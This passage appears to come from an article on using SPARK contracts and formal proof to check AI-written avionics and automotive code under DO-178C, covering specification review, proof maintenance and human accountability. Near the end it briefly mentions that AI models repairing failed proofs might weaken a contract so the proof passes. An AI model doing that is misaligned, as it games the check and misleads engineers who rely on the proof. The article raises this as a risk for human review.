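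Few people can judge both the notation and the subject. A safety engineer may know when a thrust reverser should deploy but be unable to read a long logical formula, and a proof specialist may not know why mechanics need the override. At Dassault-Aviation, a specialist in proof tools and an expert on the flight control model took about a month to set up the analysis together, after which the company's ordinary verification staff could repeat it for later versions. In the Scania experiment, the researchers had to study existing code to fill gaps in the written requirements, which isn't possible when an AI tool writes the first version.

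Engineers can also test a specification. SPARK contracts can run as run-time checks, so a safety engineer can try examples and see which results the contract accepts. The team can also give the proof tool deliberately wrong code. If a procedure that overwrites the whole list passes, the contract is too weak. These checks find only the omissions that someone thinks to test for.

The approach suits DO-178C projects better than it suits most other software projects, because at Levels A to C engineers already have to write and review detailed requirements. If they write them as contracts, proof can replace much of the comparison between requirements and code. Keeping the proofs up to date may take considerable work, though. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* notes that a new version of a proof tool may fail to prove unchanged, correct code, and that small edits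 can break proofs in ways that take a long time to trace. AI models may repair many such failures, but a person has to check that they haven't weakened a contract to do so.

Engineers also read code to learn how it works so that they can change it and investigate failures. A proof doesn't give them that understanding. Agents wrote nearly all of the software in Philipp's project, but Philipp holds that engineers remain accountable for it and must be able to read and explain it.
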